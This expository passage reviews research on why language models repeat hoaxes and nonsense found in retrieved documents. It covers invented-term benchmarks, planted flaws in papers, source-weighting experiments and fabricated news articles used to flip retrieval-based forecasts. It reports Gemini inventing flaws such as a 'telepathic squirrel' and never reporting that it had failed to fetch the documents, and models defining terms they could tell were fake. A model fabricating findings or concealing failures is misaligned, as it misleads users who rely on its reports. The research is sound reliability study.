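With an illustrative *r* of 3, four independent sources would multiply the odds by 81. The hoax's two blog posts and two preprints had a single origin, so together they should count roughly as one source and multiply the odds by 3. To make that correction, a model needs evidence that the four documents share an origin, but splitting and extraction tend to remove details that would provide it, such as authors and funders.

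The shortage of other sources is a reason for doubt, because a real eye disease would appear in textbooks and on hospital websites. But the model normally receives a list of the best matches, which may not show that nothing else in the index mentions the disease. An assistant that can run several searches could discover this by searching medical sites for the disease and finding nothing.

Restricting the search to approved sources would also help, within limits. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) explains that a curated service can trust its sources but can't cover every question, while open web search finds material of uneven quality on almost anything. In the spring of 2024, a collection of peer-reviewed medical journals would have returned nothing on bixonimania. By the end of that year, it would have returned the dermatologists' paper if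 it included *Cureus*.

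## Can models recognise nonsense when they look for it?

Sometimes the passage with the warning sign does reach the model, and the answer repeats the claim anyway. The model may be unable to tell that the text is absurd, which is a failure to detect. Or it could have told, but nothing in the request led it to check, which is a failure to look. Researchers can separate the two by giving a model the same items twice, once with an ordinary request and once with a request or hint to check. If the model goes wrong on a share *e*₀ of items the first time and *e*₁ the second, then it must have handled at least

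$$e_0 - e_1$$

of all items wrongly on the ordinary request and correctly when it looked.

### An invented term in a patient's notes

*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 300 fictional patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. Physicians validated the cases. Answers that elaborated on the invented detail counted as errors. According to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*, one chatbot described the non-existent Casper-Lew Syndrome as "a rare neurological condition" with fever, neck stiffness and headaches.

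On average, the models made this error in 66% of cases. When the team added a caution to the prompt, the error rate fell to 44%. *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group behind the study, describes the caution as a single line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, going from 53% to 23%. Medical Economics (2025) reported that the worst model, a distilled version of the Chinese model DeepSeek, was wrong in more than 80% of cases without the caution. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely words, made no significant difference.

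By the calculation above, at least 22 of the average 66 percentage points of error, and 30 of GPT-4o's 53, came from models not looking for nonsense. The remaining errors are harder to classify, because a model might not act on a single line of caution. Part of the improvement may also be spurious, because every case contained an invented term and a model that simply became suspicious of anything unfamiliar would have scored better too.

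*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (2026), a review of such experiments, classes this one as unlike real-world use because it relied on intentional misrepresentation. The objection is fair if the aim is to estimate how often doctors will run into the problem. It matters less for assistants that search the web, where some misrepresentation is intentional.

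### "Does it exist?" and "What does it mean?"

GPT-4o dates from 2024. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, tested 23 models, including some much newer ones, on a far larger set of inventions. They recombined parts of real terms and names to make 62,411 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "levamisole dermatitis", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of more than three billion documents. They then asked the models about each one in several ways. An answer was wrong if it supplied information and right if it abstained, for instance by doubting that the thing existed. These are the error rates of some of the models on a subset of about 1,000 terms:

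| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash was wrong about 42% of the terms when asked what they meant, but only 6% when asked whether they existed. So for at least 35% of the terms, it defined something it could identify as non-existent. Asking what a term means assumes that it exists, as when a user asks about bixonimania by name. The larger Llama model was slightly better than the smaller one at saying that a term didn't exist, but almost twice as likely to define it.

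Some of the low error rates reflect a general tendency not to answer. Jung and Gonen found that the small models that abstained most often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Most models still abstained much more often on invented concepts than on real ones.

They also noticed that the consumer versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude often avoid the error by searching the web first, probably because the search finds nothing. Searching doesn't protect against a hoax that has been posted online. A search for "levamisole dermatitis" may find nothing, but by May 2024 a search for "bixonimania" could return two preprints.

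The more firmly a user assumes something, the less often models challenge it. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned each of about 13,000 claims, many of them false, into five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence and citations. Models that reasoned before answering failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims overall, and 37–70% when the user demanded an article. The claims were the same throughout, so the difference comes from the request. But someone who demands a supporting article is also asking the model to argue one side, so the difference isn't purely a failure to look for nonsense.

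### Questions with no sensible answer

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench combines real technical terms in ways that make no sense, so the words themselves don't look unfamiliar as invented ones would. This resembles the cue of methods from the wrong discipline. Its 100 questions cover software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Arena, an organisation that ranks AI models, reports results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The share of answers that clearly rejected the question ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 reached 78%, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 48%.

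The developers of these models have since released newer ones, but these scores were already a large improvement. Until late 2025, models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. Size alone doesn't explain the gains, since the very large DeepSeek V3.2 scored 13%. Reasoning doesn't explain them either, since it lowered the scores of several model families. Arena suggests that training in reasoning teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use extra thinking to construct an answer.

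The benchmark measures rejection, however, and a model can recognise nonsense without rejecting it. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique based on the published answers, gives the example of a question about the "fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that this was not a standard legal term, but then defined it and built a scoring scheme on the definition. All three AI judges marked the answer as a complete failure. The critique's word search found similarly explicit recognition in 194 of 3,242 failed answers, or 6%. The true figure could be higher, because a model may recognise a problem without mentioning it.

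It is still reasonable to mark such answers as failures if the aim is to protect users, because the answers give them a method for measuring something that does not exist. Even when a model objects, it may not help users much. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models often corrected false statements indirectly or with mixed signals, and that their responses did little to prevent or correct misconceptions among readers.

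A small experiment suggests that models can both recognise nonsense and explain it, depending on what the task calls for. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) collected 200 odd sentences and asked two small models to rate how much sense each one made. The models gave lower ratings than human volunteers did. But when the same models were asked to invent a context for each sentence, those contexts raised the average human rating from about 3.9 to about 5.4 out of 7. For example, two volunteers gave "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" the lowest possible score, then raised it to 6 after reading that flashes of lightning made the objects in the portrait seem to run.

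### Nonsense in ordinary answers

All these tests either tell the model to check or score it on how well it objects. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) instead examines an ordinary request, in which a researcher asks whether anyone has already studied a question. In the main experiments, current models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to make new questions sound partly studied. For example, GPT-6 Astra judged 98% of 40 newly published research questions to be unstudied when it had to answer yes or no, but said so plainly in only 8% of its normal answers.

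Zyskind also put real terms into a fixed template to make 83 questions that nobody had studied. Each question counted as nonsense, far-fetched or a plausible gap in the literature, depending on how often its terms appear together in published papers.

| Type of question | Number of questions | Answers implying some prior study |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 30 | 1% |
| Far-fetched | 27 | 7% |
| Plausible gap | 26 | 19% |

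The models almost never cited papers on the separate terms in a nonsense question and called the combination partly studied, though nobody had asked them to look for nonsense. They could easily have done so, because each term is real and has its own literature. Given their habit of finding precedents, they should have done so if they had taken the nonsense at face value. This suggests that recent models register implausibility and that it affects what they write.

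Another explanation is that the models may have found less related work to overstate, because terms that rarely appear together also have few papers that connect them. Zyskind shows elsewhere that related work has a strong effect. When a question's closest paper was replaced with one that shared only its topic, the share of answers that hedged about whether the question was open fell from 61% to 33%. The yes-or-no judgments don't show which explanation is right, because the models called 98–100% of the questions unstudied, including the sensible ones. The gradient is therefore good evidence that ordinary answers respond to how far-fetched a question is, but weaker evidence that the models recognise nonsense.

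### Absurdities planted in papers

The nonsense in these tests fills much of a short question, but in a retrieved document it may be one phrase among thousands of words. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three flaws in each of 150 published papers on supply chains and medicine: a spelling mistake, a reversed claim (such as "fragile" for "robust") and an absurd phrase (such as "dolphin choir" for "supply chain"). They then asked the free version of Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the flaws in 60 of the papers.

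| Papers | Planted flaws | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 papers, one at a time | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| 10 papers, in batches of 7 and 3 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| 48 papers, in six batches of 8 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the last condition, the model returned neat tables of flaws with page numbers and explanations, but it had invented many of the flaws, including a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster". It never reported that it had been unable to process the documents.

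Parekh and colleagues describe this as a collapse with batch size, but the model had found 15 of the 21 flaws in a batch of seven papers, and one more paper is unlikely to have reduced its success rate from 71% to 3%. The researchers supplied every paper as a web link, and they acknowledge that the model may have failed to fetch some of them without reporting it. That seems the likelier explanation, especially as the model found none of the flaws in four of the six batches. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether Gemini can detect absurdities in text it has read, but it does show that a model may invent findings when it has little or nothing to examine.

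The first two conditions are more informative about detection, although the sample is small and each condition had only one scored run. The model found 9 of 12 absurd phrases, but only 6 of 12 reversed claims and 6 of 12 spelling mistakes. Most of the absurd phrases were "dolphin choir", so the model may not find other absurd phrases as often. Other work also suggests that reversed claims are hard to spot. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gave two older models manuscripts with known errors and an ordinary request for a review. The better model caught about two-thirds of the invalid statistical claims, but neither caught any reversed trends.

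### Length and position

Models find fewer inconsistencies as documents get longer, according to *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025). For the study, financial experts inserted one inconsistency into each of several hundred professional documents, with a median length of 35,000 tokens. A typical inconsistency was a figure in the text that disagreed with a table. GPT-5, the best model tested, found 64% of them. Experts said that checking the tables in similar documents took about four hours on average. Mismatched figures are much subtler than an acknowledgement thanking Starfleet Academy, so models would probably detect crude hoaxes more than 64% of the time.

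An error's position also affects how easily models find it. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested mostly small models on financial documents and found that errors near the end were the easiest to find and errors in the middle the hardest. If the same holds for research papers, a model given the whole April preprint would be more likely to notice the joke funders at the end than the confession in the results.

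### The wording of the task

How well a model detects nonsense depends partly on its instructions, even when they tell it to look. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, used software to search for better prompts and raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.9% to 78.5% without changing the model. A low score on a detection test can therefore be partly due to a poor prompt, so it is only a lower limit on what the model can recognise.

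A prompt can also produce false findings. In one case from *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-4o reported one error in a passage when the prompt didn't suggest a number. When told there were six, it reported six, reaching that total by including trivial points such as the spacing before a full stop. Something similar may have happened with the telepathic squirrel, since the request implied that there were flaws to find. But some unexpected findings are correct. Lovering and colleagues checked 196 inconsistencies that GPT-5 reported in 50 research papers and judged 136 to be real errors that the papers' authors had missed.

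Making a model check everything has a cost. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) examined systems that verify every assumption in a user's question before answering. They got worse at ordinary questions, because the fact-checking step rejected true assumptions that it couldn't prove. Most questions rest on true assumptions, just as most documents are not hoaxes, so even a modest rate of false alarms does a lot of damage. If a share *h* of documents are hoaxes, and a check rejects a share *d* of the hoaxes and a share *f* of the sound documents, the chance that a rejected document really is a hoax is

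$$\Pr(\text{hoax} \mid \text{rejected}) = \frac{h\,d}{h\,d + (1-h)\,f}$$

If 1% of documents were hoaxes, and the check caught 90% of them but also rejected 10% of sound documents, the assistant would throw away 11 sound documents for every hoax it caught.

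## Why does a flaw the model can recognise often leave its answer unchanged?

An assistant usually combines several documents rather than judging one alone, and a flaw it would catch when reviewing a single document may then make little difference to its answer. Two studies directly measure this gap between recognising a flaw and changing the answer. Pradhan and Goley, whose impossible confidence interval was an earlier example of crude fabrication, planted flaws in one source's message. Zhang and colleagues changed a source's record of past accuracy, which was stated in the model's prompt.

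### One analyst against three colleagues

In Pradhan and Goley's test, the model is an assistant in a workplace chat, and someone asks it for its best estimate of a number. Four sources have already given their own estimates: a boss, an institution such as a bank, an outside party such as a customer, and an in-house analyst. In one setting, an investment firm wants to know what percentage of its customers a technology company retains. The other two concern the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a virus in a county.

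The analyst is the focal source, meaning the one whose message the researchers rewrite. For any given figure, the analyst's support for it takes one of six forms:

| Form of support | Retention example |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | "I ran it through my churn model" |
| Sound method, no statistics | 18 months of sales data on 2,400 accounts |
| Sound method, valid statistics | The same data, with a 95% confidence interval of 72–78% |
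| Sound method, impossible statistics | The same data, with an interval of 74.97–75.03% |
| Wrong-discipline method, no statistics | Figures "normalized against the cohort baseline", with an adjustment for uneven variance |
| Wrong-discipline method, with statistics | The same jargon, with a measure of fit (R²) of 0.89 |

Pradhan and Goley also varied who agreed with whom, which sources had a conflict of interest, and whether the boss sounded senior. That made 2,304 versions of each setting, and each model answered every version 20 times. The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the open models Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1.

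Their main measure is the Source Preference Index (SPI), which places the model's estimate on a line between the analyst and everyone else:

$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\text{estimate} - \text{consensus}}{\text{focal value} - \text{consensus}}$$

The consensus is the average of the other three figures. Suppose the boss, the bank and the customer put retention at 85%, 82% and 80%, which averages about 82%, and the analyst puts it at 49%. If the model answers 55%, the SPI is (55 − 82)/(49 − 82), or about 0.82, so the answer is 82% of the way from the consensus to the analyst's figure. A model that followed the consensus would score 0, and one that averaged all four figures would score 0.25.

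The index is less informative when other sources agree with the analyst, because their agreement moves the consensus towards the analyst's figure and leaves little distance to measure. Comparisons are therefore most useful when no other source agrees with the analyst.

### Bad jargon and impossible numbers

When the analyst stood alone, replacing the bare claim with a sound method and valid statistics raised the SPI by 0.445 on average. In the example above, that would move the estimate by about 15 percentage points. Jargon from the wrong discipline barely increased the analyst's influence. At least one kind of cue therefore affects the answer, and the effect doesn't depend only on how technical a message looks. The wrong-discipline messages were denser in jargon than the sound ones in two settings and less dense in the third, but they had less influence in all three.

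Impossible statistics added about 74% as much pull as valid ones. In the four models that can run with or without step-by-step reasoning, SPI with impossible statistics stayed within 0.03 of SPI with valid ones in both modes. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the models respond to register, the style of language typical of a setting, and not to whether the numbers are possible. Here the register is that of competent analysis, while in a fake medical paper it would be clinical.

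This comparison is less even than it looks, because making the statistics impossible changes only a few characters, whereas the wrong-discipline version replaces the whole description of the method. That also removes the 18 months of data, which were a reason to believe the analyst. The models may have treated the strange jargon as no support for the claim, without recognising it as a warning sign. The wrong-discipline version had about as much influence as a bare claim, which fits this reading.

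The pooled figures also hide a difference between the settings. Pradhan and Goley calculated how far the model's estimate moved when each source switched between a high and a low figure, and then the analyst's share of the total movement. Equal weighting would give 25%. These are the averages over the six models:

| Setting | Bare claim | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Wrong-discipline method, with statistics |
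|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 23% | 60% | 47% | 31% |
| Advertising | 39% | 77% | 79% | 41% |
| Public health | 37% | 74% | 79% | 50% |

In the retention setting, the models did give the analyst less weight when the statistics were impossible. In the other two, they gave slightly more. The likely reason is that the three flaws differ greatly in difficulty. The retention flaw, explained earlier, takes only a basic knowledge of sampling to see. The advertising flaw requires knowing how a permutation test works. The analyst's experiment divides 14 market areas into two groups of seven, and the test compares the result with every other way of dividing them. The smallest *p*-value it can produce is therefore

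$$\frac{1}{\binom{14}{7}} = \frac{1}{3{,}432} \approx 0.00029$$

and the analyst reports 0.00003. In public health, the impossible statistic is a correlation of 0.97 between measurements so noisy that they could not correlate above about 0.75. Most careful readers would miss both of these.

The only flaw that the models partly discounted is therefore the one a careful reader might catch at a glance. A second version of the test, in which Pradhan and Goley asked which source was the most credible instead of asking for a number, supports this. Opus 4.5 chose the retention analyst 98% of the time with the valid interval and 52% with the impossible one. In the other settings, every model still chose the analyst with impossible statistics at least 89% of the time. The evidence suggests that models discount obvious flaws too little and almost entirely ignore flaws that take expertise to see.

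### Doubts that don't reach the estimate

Pradhan and Goley tested whether the models could recognise the flaws by giving them the analyst's message alone and asking for a statistical review. Opus 4.5 calculated that the retention interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7% and that the reported one was roughly 50 times too narrow. In the chat, the same model noted that the interval was "extraordinarily narrow", but then called the analyst's figure the "most methodologically rigorous" and answered 75%, an SPI of 1.

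Other models reasoned in much the same way, writing down a doubt and then setting it aside. OLMo flagged possible p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives an impressive result, but still adopted the analyst's figure over all three other sources. Qwen called the interval "almost too precise" but treated it as correct.

The researchers chose those examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples can't show how common it is. A random sample of 100 reasoning traces from all six forms of support, labelled by hand by one of the researchers, gives a better idea. Of these, 24 contained doubts about the analyst's claim, and the claim was discounted in only 6. The sample is small and includes claims with nothing wrong with them, for which setting a doubt aside would be right.

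A model may also have good reason not to act on every doubt it raises, since it would then reject good sources along with bad ones. In the review task, all six models criticised every valid claim, so Pradhan and Goley counted a review as correct only if it named the specific flaw.

How far the analyst's influence should have fallen is also debatable. An interval that is too narrow shows that the reported precision is wrong, but the 75% might still be roughly right. A sensible reader could suspect a calculation error and still trust the analyst more than the alternatives, which were a boss's hunch, a bank's unexplained figure and a second-hand remark from one customer. If the analyst invented the numbers, the reader should discard them completely, but nothing in the chat shows whether they were invented or miscalculated. Some discount seems right in either case, but the models applied none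 in two of the three settings.

Disclosing a conflict of interest made even less difference, shifting the SPI by just 0.018 on average. But the disclosures were oblique. For example, many human readers would also miss that "They came in on the B" means the customer had invested in the company's second main funding round.

### What happens inside the models

Pradhan and Goley then looked for the same pattern inside Qwen and OLMo. They began with probes, which are simple tests of whether a model's internal activity contains a given piece of information. First they recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network, after it had read the chat but before it began to reason. They averaged these over chats with a sound method, did the same for chats with a wrong-discipline method, and took the difference:

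$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{sound}} - \bar{h}_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad s = d \cdot h$$

Here *h* is the list of activations for a chat, the bars mark averages, and *s* is the probe's score for a new chat. The researchers built each probe in one setting and tested it in another, so that it couldn't succeed by memorising particular phrases. They measured success by the chance that the probe scores a random sound chat higher than a random wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5.

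The probes for the type of method scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. Equivalent probes for whether the statistics were valid or impossible scored 0.52 and 0.56, and did not pass 0.60 at any of the 64 layers in either model. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, did no better. So before reasoning, both models had a general representation of what kind of analysis they were reading, but apparently no such representation of whether its numbers were possible.

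That last result may reflect the probes more than the models. An interval that is too narrow, an unreachable *p*-value and an excessive correlation have little in common, so a direction that separates good from bad in one setting might not transfer to the next. Within the retention setting, a probe on OLMo separated valid from impossible statistics almost perfectly, although it may only have detected unusual digits. But Pradhan and Goley could decode numeric validity when the models read a claim in isolation, which suggests that combining several sources does weaken the signal.

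A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. For that, the researchers turned to causal tracing, which works in three steps:

1. The model reads the chat and answers at once, without reasoning, and the researchers record the first digit it would give on average.
2. They add random noise to the words that present the analyst's method and statistics, which changes the expected digit.
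3. They restore the original activations at one place in one layer, and measure how much of the change this undoes.

The recovery is

$$\rho = \frac{E_{\text{restored}} - E_{\text{noisy}}}{E_{\text{clean}} - E_{\text{noisy}}}$$

where each *E* is an expected first digit. If the noise lowered the digit from 7 to 5 and the restoration brought it back to 6.5, the recovery would be 0.75, and that place would evidently matter to the answer.

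In Qwen, the analyst's words mattered most in the lower layers, and the position where the answer appears became more important at around layers 46 to 52. The curves for valid and impossible statistics were almost identical. In a related analysis, the network's individual components increased the analyst's influence when the method was sound and reduced it when the message used jargon from the wrong discipline, but made no correction for impossible statistics. These results fit the behaviour but are limited evidence. The valid and impossible versions differ by only a few characters, so similar processing is unsurprising, and the method doesn't cover what happens when the model reasons at length.

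In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) ran a more direct test by changing models' internal verdicts to see whether their answers changed. They first asked models to judge a proposed answer, then, separately, gave them the same answer as outside evidence while they solved the problem. On logic puzzles, models adopted 93–100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when judging. The researchers then found an internal direction that tracked the model's verdict and pushed the activations along it. This changed a Gemma model's decisions but left a Llama model's effectively unchanged, which suggests that in Llama, at least, the internal verdict had almost no effect on the answer.

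Kawada and Kellis also describe how outside evidence wins. Let *q* be the model's probabilities before it sees the evidence and *p* its probabilities afterwards. If the evidence proposes answer *v*, the odds of *v* against another answer *y* become

$$\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = \left(\frac{q(v)}{q(y)}\right)^{w} e^{\phi}$$

where *φ* is the pull of the evidence and *w* is the weight that the model keeps on its earlier view. An ideal reasoner has a *w* of 1. In arithmetic tests on nine models, *w* was between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a model starts out favouring the correct answer over a calculator's wrong one by 9 to 1. With a *w* of 0.4, its preference drops to

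$$9^{0.4} \approx 2.4$$

to 1 before the calculator's answer exerts any pull of its own. Evidence too weak to overcome odds of 9 to 1 can then still win. The weight was also lower when the same value came from a tool than when it came from a user. That could matter for retrieval, since many assistants receive search results as the output of a tool.

### Exchanging two track records

The flaws in Pradhan and Goley's study take at least some reasoning to recognise, but the cue in Zhang and colleagues' main test takes almost none because the prompt lists each source's past results. Zhang and colleagues wrote 500 fictional scenarios and tested 13 models on them. In one, two observers disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. Trusted checks confirmed 7 of one observer's 8 earlier reports and 4 of the other's. The history-swap effect uses the measure defined earlier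 to show, in percentage points, how much swapping these two records influences the models' answers.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how large the effect should be. If past accuracy is a fair guide, the observers make mistakes independently and there are only two cabinets, the odds in favour of the better observer's claim are

$$\frac{\tfrac{7}{8} \times \tfrac{4}{8}}{\tfrac{1}{8} \times \tfrac{4}{8}} = 7$$

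to 1. Someone with nothing else to go on should therefore always side with the better observer, which would produce an effect of 100 points. GPT-6 Sol reached that figure, Qwen3.8-27B stayed at zero, and most models fell in between. The figures below come from the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. All columns after the second are effects in percentage points.

| Model | Names the better source | History swap | Evidence quality | Independent evidence | Order in text (size) |
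|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 2.5 | 8.7 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 9.2 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 8.7 | 55.0 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 12.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 7.1 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Exchanging the track records moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by less than one point, while changing the order of the paragraphs, which has no bearing on the truth, moved them by almost 44. Track records also had little effect on GPT-5.4's choices, but it mattered a great deal whether two reports came from separate observations or from the same one. A model can therefore respond to one good reason for doubt and nearly ignore another.

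Evidence quality had a small effect on every model, ranging from 0.8 to 15.1 points. In the poor-quality version, part of the object's identifier was missing; for example, a photograph showed only half of a label. A missing half-label is closer to a flaw in the document itself than a track record is, but it is much weaker evidence against a claim than a confession of fabrication would be.

Scores near 100% for naming the better observer can overstate how well a model understands track records. When both observers had equally good records, Qwen3.8-27B correctly said so only 0.3% of the time, and GPT-5.4 only 4.3%. GPT-6 Sol did so 99% of the time. Some of the models with a wide gap between how often they identified the better observer and how much they relied on it may therefore have understood the records less well than the main question implied. This can't fully explain the gap, because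 those models named the better observer whenever there was one.

The contrast between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol may also partly reflect reasoning settings, because Zhang and colleagues switched reasoning off for the Qwen models but ran the commercial models on their providers' default settings. However, reasoning made little difference to the treatment of impossible statistics in Pradhan and Goley's test, and GPT-5.4 showed a small history-swap effect under its provider's settings.

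An effect of zero might reflect a defensible policy. The scenarios include a trusted record of where things stood earlier in the day, and in the swap test both observers have the poorer kind of evidence. A cautious model could disregard their conflicting, incomplete reports and rely on the record. The choices alone don't rule this out, but a source that was right seven times out of eight would normally deserve some weight.

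Other experiments state a source's reliability as a single number, which leaves no room for misreading a track record. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Gemma and Qwen models answered questions after seeing a predictor's choice and its declared accuracy. With four options and errors spread evenly, a prediction from a source with accuracy *r* should multiply the odds of the predicted answer by

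$$\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

A prediction with an accuracy of 25%, which is chance, should have no effect, and one with an accuracy of 0% must be wrong. Both models still moved substantially towards the predicted answer in both cases, and they moved further at 1% than at 5%.

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that Qwen was similarly insensitive, following misleading hints about equally often whether the prompt called the source 20%, 50% or 90% reliable. Claude and Gemma responded more to the stated reliability. On one question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its correct answer when the source was described as 20% reliable but gave it up when the figure was 90%. This was reasonable, even though the second answer was wrong, because a source that is right nine times in ten is usually worth following.

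### Instructions to be more critical

Pradhan and Goley tried three additions to the prompt to get the model to look for flaws and act on them. One asked it to evaluate all sources critically, and another told it to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. The third gave it a checklist of the exact problems they had planted, such as a precision that didn't match the sample size, and told it to give less weight to any source that failed.

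They conclude that all three produced blanket scepticism, in which the models trusted the analyst less whether the statistics were impossible or valid. The goal is selective discounting, which means trusting bad evidence less without also trusting good evidence less. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a prompt widens the gap between valid and impossible statistics:

$$S = \left(\text{SPI}_{\text{valid}} - \text{SPI}_{\text{impossible}}\right)_{\text{after}} - \left(\text{SPI}_{\text{valid}} - \text{SPI}_{\text{impossible}}\right)_{\text{before}}$$

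Suppose the model's trust scores start at 0.60 for valid statistics and 0.57 for flawed ones. If a prompt lowers them to 0.40 and 0.37, the gap is still 0.03, so *S* is 0 and the model has become equally more sceptical of both. If the prompt lowers them to 0.50 and 0.20, the gap grows to 0.30, so *S* is 0.27 and the model has become much more discerning, although it also trusts valid statistics less. A prompt can therefore lower trust overall and still make the model more selective, so it could be worth using even if it made the model slightly too sceptical of good sources.

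Results from Zhang and colleagues count against the idea that prompts can produce only blanket scepticism. They added different material to the prompts of three Qwen models, just before the final question, and measured the history-swap effect again over all 500 scenarios:

| Added material | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
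| Relevant facts, restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, organised by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Organised facts and a weighting rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The weighting rule instructed the model to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when events occurred, but didn't specify which claim to prefer. In the two larger models, it raised the effect to about 65 points and increased sensitivity to the quality of the evidence. Blanket scepticism couldn't have produced these changes, because reducing trust in both observers equally would give a model no new reason to prefer the better one. When a trusted record settled the question, all three models still answered correctly every time.

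Restating the facts had a sizeable effect even without the rule, though it added no new information. In the two larger models, part of the problem therefore seems to be that a cue mentioned early in the prompt has lost its influence by the time the model chooses. Restating the facts had no effect on the smallest model. In a separate test, reminding Qwen3.8-27B of the exact number of correct reports left the measured effect at 0.0, so a newer model isn't necessarily easier to correct.

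The two sets of results probably differ because the instructions required different things. Zhang and colleagues gave the models a rule for using facts already stated in the prompt. Pradhan and Goley used a checklist that required the models to judge for themselves whether each source had a flaw, and these models found fault with every valid claim they reviewed. Telling such a model to act on its objections would lower its trust in everything. If this is right, prompts will help most when something other than the model has already identified the warning sign.

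Recognising a problem doesn't guarantee a better answer. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) tested how retrieval-augmented models handle contradictory evidence. Prompts that urged caution made every model more aware of the contradictions, but their effect on the safety of the answers varied by model and was often harmful. The gap between noticing contradictions and acting on them also widened in larger models. The paper attributes this gap to how models choose what to do, not to a failure to detect or represent the conflict. Training could push that choice towards repeating documents, but this would need separate evidence.

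### Real news in place of invented chats

Neither of the two main studies used real retrieved pages. Their prompts were short and tidy, and they placed the cue where the model was bound to read it. A web search returns long passages of mixed quality, often without a record of how reliable the site has been. The companies, observers and cabinets in the studies were also fictional, so the models had no knowledge from training that could contradict a source. An assistant that reads advice to put glue on pizza does have such knowledge, which should make the source easier to doubt.

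The experiments also restricted how the model could answer. Pradhan and Goley asked for a single number with a brief explanation, and Zhang and colleagues accepted only an option letter. In a normal conversation, an assistant could give the analyst's figure and warn the user about the interval, or refuse to choose between two observers. Some of the doubts that had no effect on these answers might have appeared there as caveats, though how much those caveats would help the user is a separate question.

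Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, came closer to real conditions by testing forecasting systems on archives of genuine news. For each question about a share price or a prediction market, they wrote one article about an invented event that pointed in a chosen direction. Adding the article to the model's input reversed 82% of the share-price forecasts and 74% of the prediction-market forecasts that had pointed the other way. It changed the share-price decision in 64% of cases, compared with 22% for a genuine article in the same position. Part of that difference must reflect relevance, because the genuine articles weren't written to bear on the question.

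The models had trouble distinguishing these fabrications from genuine articles. When shown one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated, they labelled 98% of the invented articles as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones. If 1% of passages were fabricated, only about 2% of those flagged would be. When Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, information an ordinary search doesn't provide, the models picked the right one 94% of the time. They could identify the most suspicious passage, but not how suspicious a passage had to be before they should reject it.

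These articles were designed to be realistic and had no joke funders or admissions that they were made up, so believing them is a more forgivable mistake than believing in bixonimania. The models also seldom questioned whether the events were real. In the simplest system, which searches once and makes one forecast, 95% of the written explanations gave the invented event as the reason for the forecast, and only 6% expressed any doubt that it had happened.

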